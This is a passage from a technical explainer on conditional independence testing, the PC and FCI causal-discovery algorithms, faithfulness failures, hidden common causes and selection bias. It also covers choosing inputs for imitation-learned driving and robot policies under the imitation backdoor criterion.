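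The test can also produce too many false positives. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, give the example *X* = *Z* · *N*<sub>1</sub> and *Y* = *Z* · *N*<sub>2</sub>, where *Z*, *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub> are independent standard normal variables. *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*, but both tend to be far from zero when *Z* is. In large samples, this gives the test statistic z a variance of 3 instead of 1, so a test at the 5% level rejects conditional independence about 26% of the time.

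### Tests for categories and nonlinear relationships

If all variables are categories, the analyst can sort the records into groups with the same values of *Z* and count how often each combination of *X* and *Y* occurs in each group. The statistic G² compares these counts with the counts expected under independence:

G² = 2 Σ *n<sub>xyz</sub>* ln[*n<sub>xyz</sub>* *n<sub>z</sub>* / (*n<sub>xz</sub>* *n<sub>yz</sub>*)].

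Here *n<sub>xyz</sub>* is the number of records with a given combination of all three values, and the other terms count records that match on fewer variables. The older χ² test uses the same table and usually gives a similar result. Neither test assumes a particular form of relationship, and the time per test grows linearly with the number of records.

The tests need enough records in each group. Ten yes-or-no conditioning variables split the data into 1,024 groups, so a dataset of 1,000 records has less than one record per group on average. Even if every group is well filled, having so many groups adds noise, so detecting a dependence of the same overall strength with 80% power takes about 15 times as many records as it would without conditioning variables.

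Analysts often sort continuous variables into bins to use these tests. Averin and colleagues warn that the test then applies to the binned variables instead of the original ones. Suppose *Z* is a standard normal variable, and *X* and *Y* each equal *Z* plus independent standard normal noise. *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*. If the analyst replaces *Z* with two bins, "low" and "high", *Z* still varies within each bin, so *X* and *Y* have a correlation of about 0.27 within each bin. With 1,000 records, a test will almost certainly detect this correlation, and PC will keep a false edge between *X* and *Y*.

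When the variables are of different types, such as speed in kilometres per hour and braking as yes or no, the analyst can use a regression instead of the table. They fit one model that predicts braking from *Z* and another that predicts it from *Z* and *X*, then test whether adding *X* improves the fit. This is fairly quick but depends on choosing the right form of model.

Kernel tests avoid this choice. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are, and using one amounts to describing each variable by many nonlinear features. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) removes from the features of *X* and *Y* whatever *Z* can predict, then checks whether what remains still varies together. It can detect that a driver brakes on both sides of the lane, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of records, so ten times as many records take about 1,000 times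 as long. Faster versions use a small random set of features, and their running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of records.

Another approach estimates the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *X* reveals about *Y* once *Z* is known. It is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent. For each record, the method finds the distance to the *k*-th nearest other record when it compares all three variables. It then counts the records within that distance when it compares only *Z*, only *X* and *Z*, or only *Y* and *Z*. The estimate is

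ψ(*k*) + average of [ψ(*k<sub>Z</sub>*) − ψ(*k<sub>XZ</sub>*) − ψ(*k<sub>YZ</sub>*)],

where ψ, the digamma function, is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The estimate is therefore close to the average logarithm of *k* · *k<sub>Z</sub>* / (*k<sub>XZ</sub>* · *k<sub>YZ</sub>*), the same ratio as in G², with neighbourhoods in place of table cells.

There is no formula for the distribution of this estimate under conditional independence, so the software approximates how large the estimate becomes by chance. It shuffles the values of *X* among records with similar *Z*, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times.

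| Test | Assumptions | Time per test, for *n* records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's z | linear relationships, normal distribution | independent of *n* after a first pass | misses nonlinear dependence |
| G² and χ² | categories, with enough records per group | proportional to *n* | groups empty out as conditioning variables are added |
| Kernel (KCI) | very few | proportional to *n*³ | slow, and sensitive to the choice of kernel |
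| Nearest neighbours | very few | proportional to *n* log *n*, times the number of shuffles | needs large samples, weak with many conditioning variables |

All these tests lose power as the conditioning set grows, so Averin and colleagues advise limiting its size when records are scarce. They recommend the simple tests when the assumptions of those tests hold, because they have the most power for the computation they require. All the tests also assume that records are independent, but consecutive video frames are not.

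### Why no test works for all continuous data

Shah and Peters prove that if *Z* is continuous, no useful test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution. An analyst who doubts the assumptions of Fisher's z therefore can't avoid assumptions altogether by switching tests. Suppose a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for every continuous distribution in which *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*. Then, for every distribution in which they are dependent given *Z*, the test detects the dependence with probability at most α. A 5% test with this guarantee is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence one time in twenty. This is true for any sample size, even if the variables have a limited range.

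The proof encodes *X* in the later decimal places of *Z*. For example, if *X* is 0.58 and *Z* is 0.7312946 in one record, keeping the first six decimals of *Z* and appending the digits of *X* gives a new *Z* of 0.73129458. When every record is changed this way, each new *Z* is within a millionth of the old one but also contains *X*. Once the new *Z* is known, *X* adds no information about *Y*, so *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent given the new *Z*, however strongly they depended on each other before.

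A test will give almost the same results on the original and the new data. If it rejects independence in more than a share α of samples from the original distribution, it will also do so in samples from the new one, where independence is true, which breaks the guarantee that false rejections stay at or below α. The full proof uses binary digits, adds a little noise to keep the variables continuous, and deals with tests that react to tiny changes.

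A pedestrian's position is unlikely to be encoded in the seventh decimal place of a car's speed, but a test can only rule out such cases by assuming something about how *X* and *Y* depend on *Z*, for instance that they change smoothly with it. Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a test requires knowledge of the subject being studied.

The theorem does not cover some easier problems. Shuffling one variable always gives a valid test of unconditional independence. If *Z* has only a few possible values, the analyst can test independence separately for each value. Conditional independence is also testable if the distribution of *X* given *Z* is known, as in an experiment that assigns *X* at random. But the theorem still applies when *X* or *Y* is a yes-or-no variable, as in a test of whether braking is independent of the brake light given the car's exact speed.

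Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge, the generalised covariance measure. It works in three steps.

1. Predict *X* from *Z* and *Y* from *Z*, using any regression method.
2. For each record, multiply the two prediction errors to get a product *R*.
3. Compute *T* = √*n* · (mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*), and reject independence if *T* is too far from zero for a standard normal variable.

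The false-alarm rate approaches α if the regressions are accurate enough. Mainly, the product of their mean squared errors, measured against the best possible predictions, must shrink faster than 1/*n*. This holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, which is a fairly slow rate. In the example with *X* = *Z* · *N*<sub>1</sub> and *Y* = *Z* · *N*<sub>2</sub>, the test has the right false-alarm rate because it uses the actual spread of the products of the residuals.

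The measure detects only dependences that leave the prediction errors correlated on average, so it would miss the pattern of the driver who brakes on both sides of the lane. An analyst who suspects such a pattern can add the square of the car's position as another variable, but has to decide this without looking at the data.

### How one wrong answer spreads

A wrong test result can change parts of the graph that the test did not involve. In the earlier four-variable example, PC found the correct graph, pedestrian → braking ← red signal, with braking → brake light. Suppose the record contains few pedestrians, and the first test of pedestrian and braking fails to reject independence, so PC deletes the edge between them. PC also correctly deletes the edge between pedestrian and brake light, which are independent given braking.

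After this one miss, the pedestrian has no edges in the graph, even though it is a cause of braking. PC therefore cannot find the collider at braking, and it leaves the other two edges, red signal – braking – brake light, undirected.

A miss can also create false arrows. Take the chain pedestrian → braking → brake light, and suppose PC fails to detect the dependence between pedestrian and light. It deletes their edge and records the empty set as their separating set. Because this set does not contain braking, PC draws

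pedestrian → braking ← brake light.

With perfect tests, PC would have left both edges undirected. Because a test missed a dependence, PC instead outputs a graph in which the brake light causes the driver to brake, which is the same mistake the cloned driving policy made.

Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, study this kind of error in a chain *X* → *Y* → *Z*, where *Y* is 0.2 · *X* plus noise and *Z* is 0.2 · *Y* plus noise. Each link is fairly easy to detect, but the total effect of *X* on *Z* is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They write that PC finds *X* and *Z* independent in most simulations even with 10,000 records. This does not fit the formula for Fisher's z, the test they used at the 5% level. The correlation between *X* and *Z* is about 0.039, so with 10,000 records z averages about 3.9 and the test misses the dependence in only 2% to 3% of samples.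 With 1,000 records, z averages about 1.2 and the test misses the dependence in about three quarters of samples.

The resulting graph, *X* → *Y* ← *Z*, contains no sign of the mistake, because it implies that *X* and *Z* are independent, as the test found, and that *Y* depends on both, which is true. Testing *X* and *Z* given *Y* would expose the error, because the graph implies that they are dependent given *Y* and the data would show independence. Standard PC never runs this test because it has already deleted the edge between *X* and *Z*, but some variants do and can detect the contradiction.

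Other errors produce visible contradictions. Faltenbacher and colleagues describe a long chain of variables with a collider at each end. Meek's rules direct all the edges in the chain to the right when applied from the left-hand collider, but to the left when applied from the right-hand one. No causal graph fits both, so at least one test result must be wrong or an assumption must fail. Some programs mark the conflict, while others hide it by keeping the first direction or overwriting it with the last. If the left-hand collider is false, every other arrow that PC derived from it may also be false, even in parts of the graph without a conflict.

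A small change in the true graph can determine whether an error is visible as a contradiction between PC's output and its test results. Suppose *X* affects *Y* both directly and through *Z*, and the two effects cancel exactly, so that *X* and *Y* are independent, which violates faithfulness. PC deletes the edge between *X* and *Y* and draws *X* → *Z* ← *Y*, which agrees with all its test results. If the indirect effect instead runs through two variables, *Z* and then *W*, and still cancels the direct effect, PC returns the chain *X* – *Z* – *W* – *Y*. In this chain, *X* and *Y* should be dependent, but PC's first test found them independent.

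Faltenbacher and colleagues prove that a wrong graph agrees with all of the PC algorithm's test results exactly when some distribution faithful to that graph would produce the same results. In that case, the test results and the output graph alone contain no evidence of the error.

### Strong faithfulness

If the strengths of the causal effects are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that two of them cancel exactly is zero. This is the usual argument for assuming faithfulness. But a test on finite data cannot distinguish a partial correlation of zero from one close to zero, so near-cancellations, which are common, are the bigger problem in practice.

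Suppose exercise increases how much people eat, with a coefficient of 0.5. Eating more increases their weight, with a coefficient of 0.6, and exercise directly reduces weight, with a coefficient of −0.25. If all the noise terms have variance 1, the covariance of exercise and weight is −0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.05, and their correlation is about 0.04. With 1,000 records, Fisher's z test fails to detect this correlation in about 73% of samples, and in those samples PC deletes the edge from exercise to weight.

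The direct effect of exercise on weight is easy to detect with 1,000 records. Given how much people eat, the partial correlation between exercise and weight is about −0.22, so z is about −7. An analyst who knew that exercise came first, then eating, then weight would need only this test to decide whether to draw the arrow from exercise to weight. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) makes the same point about a three-variable graph. Cancellations between paths do no harm if the order is known, but PC runs extra tests when the order is unknown, and any of these may involve paths that nearly cancel.

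Strong faithfulness excludes these cases by assumption. For jointly normal variables, it requires every partial correlation to exceed some λ in absolute value, unless the graph forces that correlation to be zero. Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes introduced the condition so that a single sample size would work for all the graphs and distributions under consideration, which faithfulness alone cannot guarantee. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) argues that, without substantial background knowledge, a condition of this kind is close to necessary for such a guarantee.

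Uhler and colleagues measured how often the condition fails. They generated random graphs with 10 variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, and drew the strength of each effect uniformly from the range −1 to 1. The right-hand column below gives the sample size corresponding to each of their thresholds for Fisher's z at the 5% level.

| λ | Share of random models that violate strong faithfulness | Records needed to detect a partial correlation of λ half the time |
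|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 400 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | about 40,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | about 4 million |

Even with 4 million records, about 70% of these small, sparse models contain at least one dependence that a test would miss at least half the time.

PC does not run every possible test, so it can avoid some of these weak dependences. The share of violations fell slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only tests between variables that share an arrow, with conditioning sets no larger than the highest number of neighbours. The results also depend on how they drew the effects, since many were close to zero. Repeating the simulations with every effect at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size reduced violations in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones.

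Strong effects can cancel if two variables are connected by more than one path. In a tree, where only one path connects any two variables, a dependence can be weak only if some of the effects along that path are weak. For a tree with 10 variables and λ = 0.01, the paper's lower bound on the share of models with a violation is about 9%. Adding one edge to connect the variables in a ring raises the bound to 37%.

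These results weaken Kalisch and Bühlmann's guarantee for data with more variables than records. The guarantee relies on a lower limit for the size of non-zero partial correlations. Uhler and colleagues show that if the effects are spread evenly, this condition fails even for trees unless the number of variables grows more slowly than the square root of the number of records. They call PC's success with more variables than records "rather unrealistic" without special assumptions about the effects. Their analysis covers only linear models with normal noise, but *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) reports that later work on nonlinear models and neural networks confirmed the findings.

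### Checks that do not need the true graph

With real data, the true graph is unknown, but an analyst can still check whether the graph PC returns agrees with PC's own test results. Faltenbacher and colleagues propose a coherency score, the share of those results that agree with the graph. Computing it requires no further tests. A score below 1 means that some test result was wrong or that no causal graph over the measured variables fits the data.

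On a standard dataset with six technical features of 392 cars, PC reports no orientation conflicts, but the score is 0.917, so about 8% of the test results contradict the graph. The tests found fuel economy and engine displacement independent given each of three different sets, only one of which contains horsepower. Whether PC draws horsepower as a collider depends on which set it tests first. Both versions of the graph have the same score, so the score does not help to choose between them.

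In simulations with about 10,400 random graphs of four to nine variables, lower scores were associated with more wrong edges on average. These graphs had strong effects, with coefficients between 0.8 and 1.2, so the simulations provide little evidence about misses caused by weak effects.

The score can also help distinguish sampling error from a failed assumption. If the assumptions hold, the score approaches 1 as the number of records grows. In the example where two effects cancel and one runs through *Z* and *W*, it stayed at about 0.88 with both 1,000 and 10,000 records. But a failed assumption does not always lower the score. If hidden common causes make every pair of variables dependent, PC deletes no edges and its output contradicts none of its tests.

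Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Compatibility*, run the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and check whether one causal model could explain all the resulting graphs. In one of their examples, running PC on *X*, *Y* and a third variable gives a graph in which *X* causes *Y*. Replacing the third variable with a different one gives a graph in which *Y* causes *X*, because an accidental independence violates faithfulness. Repeating the analysis on different subsets of the records would not expose this error, since the independence is real and appears in every large sample.

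An incompatibility means that an assumption failed or that a sample was too small. With PC, however, the check itself can violate causal sufficiency by leaving out a common cause of two other variables, even if the full dataset satisfied that assumption. Faller and colleagues therefore used RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, in their main experiments.

Faller and colleagues ran RCD on 100 simulated datasets that met its assumptions. Incompatible results were still common, and datasets with more of them tended to have more errors in the full graph. The correlation was 0.52 after accounting for how densely connected the true graphs were. They then used the incompatibility score to choose between two settings of RCD's significance levels. The setting with the better score gave the more accurate graph for 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one for 28%.

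Faller and colleagues give no threshold for a good score, and even a perfect score can be worthless. They describe an algorithm that sorts the variables by a simple statistical property, draws an arrow from each variable to all later ones, and adds a possible hidden common cause for every pair. Its results on different subsets of the variables never contradict each other, because the order of the variables stays the same and the graphs imply nothing testable about the effect of any intervention.

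## Hidden common causes and selected records

Logs of decisions often violate causal sufficiency, PC's assumption that no common cause is missing, because experts see, hear and remember things that are not in the log. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the camera missed. The driver of the car alongside also brakes for the pedestrian, and the camera records that car's braking.

Suppose the pedestrian appears in 10% of cases. Each driver brakes with probability 90% if there is a pedestrian and 5% otherwise, and neither reacts to the other. In the log, the driver then brakes in 62% of the cases where the other car brakes and in 6% of the cases where it doesn't. Conditioning on the recorded variables doesn't make the two independent, so PC joins them with an edge. If the other car tends to brake a moment earlier, the time order directs this edge toward the driver's braking, so the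 other car's braking looks like a cause. But if someone made the other car brake at random moments, the driver would brake in only 13.5% of those cases, which is the driver's overall rate.

Hidden causes can also produce false arrows when the time order isn't used. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) gives the example *X*<sub>1</sub> ← *L*<sub>1</sub> → *X*<sub>2</sub> ← *L*<sub>2</sub> → *X*<sub>3</sub>, where *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> are hidden. The only independence among the recorded variables is between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub>, so PC returns *X*<sub>1</sub> → *X*<sub>2</sub> ← *X*<sub>3</sub>. Both arrows are false, although every test was correct and the graph agrees with all the results.

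### The FCI algorithm

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) is a modification of PC that drops causal sufficiency but keeps faithfulness. It allows any number of hidden variables and returns a partial ancestral graph, which contains only the recorded variables. Each end of an edge in this graph has one of three marks. For an edge between *X* and *Y*, the mark at *Y* means the following:

- An arrowhead means that *Y* is not a cause of *X*, either directly or through other variables.
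- A tail means that *Y* is a cause of *X*, directly or through other variables.
- A circle means that the independences fit some graphs with a tail at *Y* and others with an arrowhead.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *X* → *Y* | *X* causes *Y*; they may also share a hidden cause |
| *X* ↔ *Y* | neither causes the other; a hidden cause links them |
| *X* o→ *Y* | *Y* does not cause *X*; *X* may cause *Y*, or a hidden cause may link them |
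| *X* o–o *Y* | either may cause the other, or a hidden cause may link them |

These readings hold if the data were not filtered. In the example with two hidden causes, FCI returns *X*<sub>1</sub> o→ *X*<sub>2</sub> ←o *X*<sub>3</sub>. This output means only that *X*<sub>2</sub> causes neither *X*<sub>1</sub> nor *X*<sub>3</sub>, which is true.

FCI runs in five steps.

1. Find a skeleton as PC does, but with a circle at both ends of every edge.
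2. Draw the colliders as PC does.
3. Use this provisional graph to list further variables to condition on, test the remaining edges again, and delete an edge if some set of these variables separates its ends.
4. Turn all the marks back into circles and draw the colliders again from the corrected skeleton.
5. Apply ten rules that replace circles with arrowheads or tails.

The extra tests are necessary because PC conditions only on neighbours, and these may not be enough if some parents are hidden. Take the path

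*X*<sub>1</sub> ← *L*<sub>1</sub> → *X*<sub>2</sub> ← *X*<sub>3</sub> → *X*<sub>4</sub> ← *L*<sub>2</sub> → *X*<sub>5</sub>,

with two more arrows, *X*<sub>2</sub> → *X*<sub>5</sub> and *X*<sub>4</sub> → *X*<sub>1</sub>. To separate *X*<sub>1</sub> from *X*<sub>5</sub>, one has to condition on *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>4</sub>, which block the short paths between them. But both are colliders on the long path, so conditioning on them opens it, and only *X*<sub>3</sub> can close it again. *X*<sub>3</sub> is a neighbour of neither *X*<sub>1</sub> nor *X*<sub>5</sub>, so PC never runs the test that would remove their edge.

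The list for *X*<sub>1</sub> contains every variable connected to *X*<sub>1</sub> by a path on which each intermediate variable is a collider or forms a triangle with its two neighbors on the path. FCI finds *X*<sub>3</sub> by following the path from *X*<sub>1</sub> through the collider *X*<sub>2</sub>.

Spirtes and colleagues proved that FCI's marks are correct if all the test results are correct. Jiji Zhang later added rules that make FCI complete, meaning that no method could replace any of the remaining circles using the independences alone.

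### An edge with two arrowheads

The missed pedestrian leaves a trace in the record if each driver also has a separate reason to brake. Let *A* be an obstacle ahead of the other car, *X* the other car's braking, *Y* the driver's braking and *B* an obstacle ahead of the driver. *H* is the pedestrian, whom the record lacks. The true graph is

*A* → *X* ← *H* → *Y* ← *B*.

*A* is independent of *Y* and *B*, and *B* is independent of *X*. PC therefore removes the edges *A* – *Y*, *A* – *B* and *X* – *B*, and records the empty set as the separating set for each pair. This leaves the skeleton *A* – *X* – *Y* – *B*.

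Because these separating sets contain neither *X* nor *Y*, PC draws two colliders, *A* → *X* ← *Y* and *X* → *Y* ← *B*. The edge between *X* and *Y* would have to point both ways, which no causal graph allows. If the software keeps *Y* → *X*, its output contains *B* → *Y* → *X*, implying that *B* and *X* are dependent. If it keeps *X* → *Y*, the output contains *A* → *X* → *Y*, implying that *A* and *Y* are dependent. Either graph contradicts the result of a test that PC has already run. Colombo and colleagues use the same structure to show that hidden variables can produce a set of independences that fits no causal graph over the recorded variables.

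The independences do force both arrowheads. Suppose *X* caused *Y*. *A* and *X* are linked, whether because *A* causes *X*, *X* causes *A* or something hidden causes both. In each case a path from *A* through *X* to *Y* would be open, and *A* and *Y* would be dependent. They are independent, so *X* does not cause *Y*. The same argument with *B* shows that *Y* does not cause *X*. Yet *X* and *Y* are dependent whatever one conditions on, so they must share a hidden cause. FCI returns

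*A* o→ *X* ↔ *Y* ←o *B*.

The analyst can conclude from this that the other car's braking does not cause the driver's. Without the two obstacles in the record, FCI would return only *X* o–o *Y*.

On real data, two arrowheads on an edge are weaker evidence of a hidden common cause, since a wrong test result can also produce them. Colombo and colleagues note that with finite samples, FCI tends to draw too many colliders, which can lead to long chains of ↔ edges.

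### What FCI leaves open and what it costs

FCI can replace circles only if it has some arrowheads to start from, and these come from colliders. The share of ends it leaves undetermined therefore varies with the graph. With perfect tests and no knowledge of the time order, the small examples so far give these results:

| True graph | Ends left as circles |
|---|---|
| pedestrian → braking → brake light | 4 of 4 |
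| *X*<sub>1</sub> ← *L*<sub>1</sub> → *X*<sub>2</sub> ← *L*<sub>2</sub> → *X*<sub>3</sub> | 2 of 4 |
| *A* → *X* ← *H* → *Y* ← *B* | 2 of 6 |
| pedestrian → braking ← red signal, braking → brake light | 2 of 6 |

For choosing a policy's inputs, the important mark on the edge between an observation and the action is the one at the observation's end. A tail there means that the observation causes the action, and an arrowhead means that it doesn't. In the four-variable case, FCI rules out the nuisance variable, the other car's braking, but leaves a circle at *B*, the obstacle ahead of the driver. *B* does cause the action, but the circle means that FCI hasn't confirmed this.

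An earlier variable can supply the missing tail. Suppose the log also records roadworks, which make obstacles more likely and affect the driver only through them. Roadworks and braking are then independent given the obstacle. If the time order is known, the edge between roadworks and obstacle has an arrowhead at the obstacle. If the obstacle and braking merely shared a hidden cause, the obstacle would be a collider between roadworks and that cause, and conditioning on it would make roadworks and braking dependent. FCI's first orientation rule, described in *Fast Causal Inference with Non-Random Missingness by Test-Wise Deletion* (2017), therefore puts a tail at the obstacle on its edge with braking. Few driving logs are likely to contain such a variable for every observation.

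FCI is slow, mainly because of the extra tests in its third step. It may have to test an edge given every subset of the longer list, and a list of 25 variables, which Colombo and colleagues consider about the practical limit, has about 33 million subsets. Their alternative, Really Fast Causal Inference (RFCI), skips these tests and runs a few others before it draws a collider. In simulations with 500 variables, some of them hidden, RFCI took about 40 seconds and the fastest versions of FCI took about 10,000. RFCI may keep an edge that FCI would remove, but with perfect tests on 3,000 small random graphs, the two outputs differed in only six cases, each time by one edge.

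Other researchers have had similar trouble running FCI. *An efficient search-and-score algorithm for ancestral graphs using multivariate information scores* (2024) compares methods on four standard networks with up to 20% of the variables hidden. FCI gave results at all sample sizes for only one network, and for another it gave results only up to 1,000 records. *Causal Structural Learning Via Local Graphs* (2021) includes graphs of 100 variables in which a few variables have very many neighbours. Even when FCI was given perfect test results, the comparison could include only the runs that finished within eight hours.

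*Comparative Benchmarking of Causal Discovery Techniques* (2017) states that FCI's running time can grow exponentially even on sparse graphs, whereas a variant called FCI+ takes polynomial time on them. *Recursive Causal Discovery* (Mokhtarian, Elahi and colleagues, 2024) gives the upper limit for FCI+ as order *n*<sup>2(Δ+2)</sup> tests for *n* variables with at most Δ neighbours each. For 100 variables with at most three neighbours each, this is still 10<sup>20</sup> tests. The paper also proves that, for some graphs with hidden causes, any algorithm requires a number of tests that is exponential in the size of a certain local group. This group consists of a variable's parents, all the variables connected to it by chains of ↔ edges, and the parents of those variables.

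The large number of tests also gives FCI more chances to delete a true edge. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) proposes running only the tests that a preliminary search suggests. It also describes a shortcut named LV-Dumb, which searches for the best causal graph without hidden variables and then converts it into a partial ancestral graph. LV-Dumb isn't guaranteed to be right when there are hidden common causes, but it was often as accurate as the more careful method. It seems that on finite data, FCI's extra tests can introduce more errors than they prevent.

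### When only successful runs are kept

Selecting cases for a dataset can also create dependences. Colombo and colleagues use the term selection variable for an unmeasured variable that determines whether a case enters the data. Analysing the selected cases amounts to conditioning on this variable, and if it is a collider, its causes become dependent.

Someone preparing demonstrations for a policy might discard the failed runs. Suppose drivers deliver parcels on dry and wet roads and choose their speed without regard to the road. Each combination of road and speed occurs in 100 runs.

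| Road | Speed | All runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | slow | 100 | 90 |
| dry | fast | 100 | 80 |
| wet | slow | 100 | 80 |
| wet | fast | 100 | 20 |

In the full data, the drivers go slowly in half of the runs on either kind of road, so road and speed are independent. Among the 270 successful runs, they go slowly in 53% of dry-road runs (90 of 170) and 80% of wet-road runs (80 of 100). A χ² test on the successful runs gives 19.8, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. PC would keep the edge between road and speed, and an analyst who knows that the road condition was set before the speed would conclude that these drivers slow down in the wet.

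A policy cloned from the successful runs would also learn this rule. That helps in this example, because discarding failures gives more weight to the choices that worked. A policy that copies the speeds in the filtered data succeeds in about 77% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the drivers. But the filtered data lead to a false conclusion about what the drivers responded to.

FCI allows for selection in how it defines its marks. On an edge between *X* and *Y*, a tail at *Y* means that *Y* causes *X* or the selection, and an arrowhead at *Y* means that it causes neither. The correct edge between road and speed has a tail at both ends, because both affect success, which determines which runs remain. From these two variables alone, FCI returns road o–o speed. Adding an arrowhead at speed because the road came first would be a mistake, since speed causes the selection. Time order therefore doesn't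 justify an arrowhead at the action in filtered data. Keeping the failed runs avoids this problem.

### Imitation with hidden causes and a known graph

Causal imitation learning uses a supplied causal graph, including its hidden variables, to work out which inputs allow a policy to match the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates the problem with drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings show the speeds and positions of the cars, *Z*, and a driver's acceleration, *X*. The driver also reacts to the tail light of the car in front, *L*, which the drone cannot see. The quality of the driving, *Y*, is not recorded either.

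In the simplest version, every variable is 0 or 1. *L* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *Z* is, and the right action depends on both. The expert sees both and always earns a reward of 1. Given only *Z*, the expert's action is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A policy that sees only *Z* and reproduces this distribution perfectly therefore chooses at random, and its average reward is 0.5. No policy that sees only *Z* can do better.

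Zhang and colleagues give a test for such cases, the imitation backdoor criterion, which they write as π-backdoor. A set of recorded variables ***Z*** satisfies it if

- the policy may use every variable in ***Z***, and none of them is an effect of the action, and
- ***Z*** d-separates the action *X* from the outcome *Y* once all arrows out of *X* are deleted.

Deleting these arrows removes the action's influence on the outcome and leaves only the paths through common causes. If ***Z*** blocks all of these paths, anything else that influenced the expert's action was connected with the outcome only through that action. The policy can then draw its action at random from P(*x* | ***z***), the expert's distribution of actions given ***Z***. Zhang and colleagues prove that this policy produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert. If no set satisfies the criterion, the graph alone can't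 guarantee that any policy will do so.

Ordinary behavioural cloning satisfies this criterion if the policy's inputs include everything that influences the expert's action. The drone example fails it because the path *X* ← *L* → *Y* has no recorded variable between *X* and *Y*. If the tail light affected the driver but not the outcome, *Z* would satisfy the criterion and cloning from *Z* would work.

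More inputs can break the criterion. In a second version of the motorway example, the drone also records the braking of a car alongside, *W*. The tail light affects both this braking and the driver but not the outcome directly, and the weather, which is hidden, affects both the braking and the outcome. This gives the path

*X* ← *L* → *W* ← weather → *Y*.

*W* is a collider, so the path is blocked unless the policy conditions on *W*. In a simulation, a policy that used only *Z* as input reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018. Adding *W* as an input increased the distance to 0.2937.

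However, a policy can sometimes do better with the car alongside as an input. In the example with the missed pedestrian, no set of inputs satisfies the criterion, because the pedestrian affects both the driver's action and the outcome. The driver brakes for 90% of pedestrians. A clone that sees the other car's braking would brake for 56%, and one that ignores it and brakes at the driver's overall rate would brake for 13.5%. The other car's braking is not a cause, but it is evidence of the pedestrian as long as the driver in the next lane is attentive. The criterion identifies when a policy can match the expert, but it does not rank the policies that fall short.

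When the criterion fails, one can sometimes still use the recorded probabilities to find a policy that matches the expert's outcome. Suppose a recorded variable *S* carries all of the action's influence on the outcome. A policy that gives *S* the same distribution as in the expert's recordings then also matches the distribution of the unrecorded outcome. Finding such a policy requires a graph from which one can calculate how each policy would affect *S*.

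*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to a sequence of actions. It finds a set of inputs for each action, starting with the last and working backwards. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates hidden variables that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. It uses the earlier history of a run as an instrument, a variable that is related to the policy's inputs but not to the noise. This worked better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, but it relies on the history being unrelated to the noise.

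*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, July 2026) applies the sequential criterion to runs of up to 2,000 steps. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also affects whether the robot reaches the goal. The compass is a collider, so the criterion excludes it. In a second task, a humanoid robot walks through a maze during tremors, and the criterion excludes a vibration sensor.

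Tagor and colleagues then changed the wind or the tremors and measured how often each policy reached the goal. The table shows the results for behavioural cloning.

| Task | Expert | Cloning without the disturbed sensor | Cloning with all observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
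| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The difference in the last row is within the margin of error. The benefit depends on how badly the sensor is disturbed. When the wind had only 15% of its full effect on the compass, one of the other learning methods did slightly better in the medium maze with the compass than without it (80.5% against 76.6%). Before the conditions changed, policies with and without the disturbed sensor scored about the same, so testing under the training conditions would not have revealed the problem.

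All of this depends on a known graph. Tagor and colleagues warn that omitting an arrow from a hidden cause to the action can lead to choosing the wrong inputs. They call learning the graph from data, either beforehand or together with the policy, "an important open problem".

FCI could supply only part of such a graph. In the drone example, *Z* satisfies the criterion if the tail light has no effect on the outcome, and fails if it does. The recordings contain neither the tail light nor the outcome. The graphs with and without this effect can therefore produce the same data on *Z* and *X*, so no independence test on those data can determine whether the driver can be imitated.

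## Choosing a policy's inputs from a causal graph

Even with a correct causal graph of the recorded variables and no hidden causes, the analyst still has to decide which of these variables the policy should receive.

### Three candidate sets of inputs

In the earlier four-variable example, a pedestrian or a red signal makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the brake light. Three more variables help to tell the candidate sets apart. A nearby school makes pedestrians more likely, a wiring fault can also turn on the brake light, and the driver behind brakes on seeing the light. The graph is then

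school → pedestrian → braking ← red signal,

with braking → brake light ← wiring fault, and brake light → car behind brakes.

| Candidate set | Members |
|---|---|
| All variables correlated with braking | school, pedestrian, red signal, brake light, car behind |
| Markov blanket of braking | pedestrian, red signal, brake light, wiring fault |
| Parents of braking | pedestrian, red signal |

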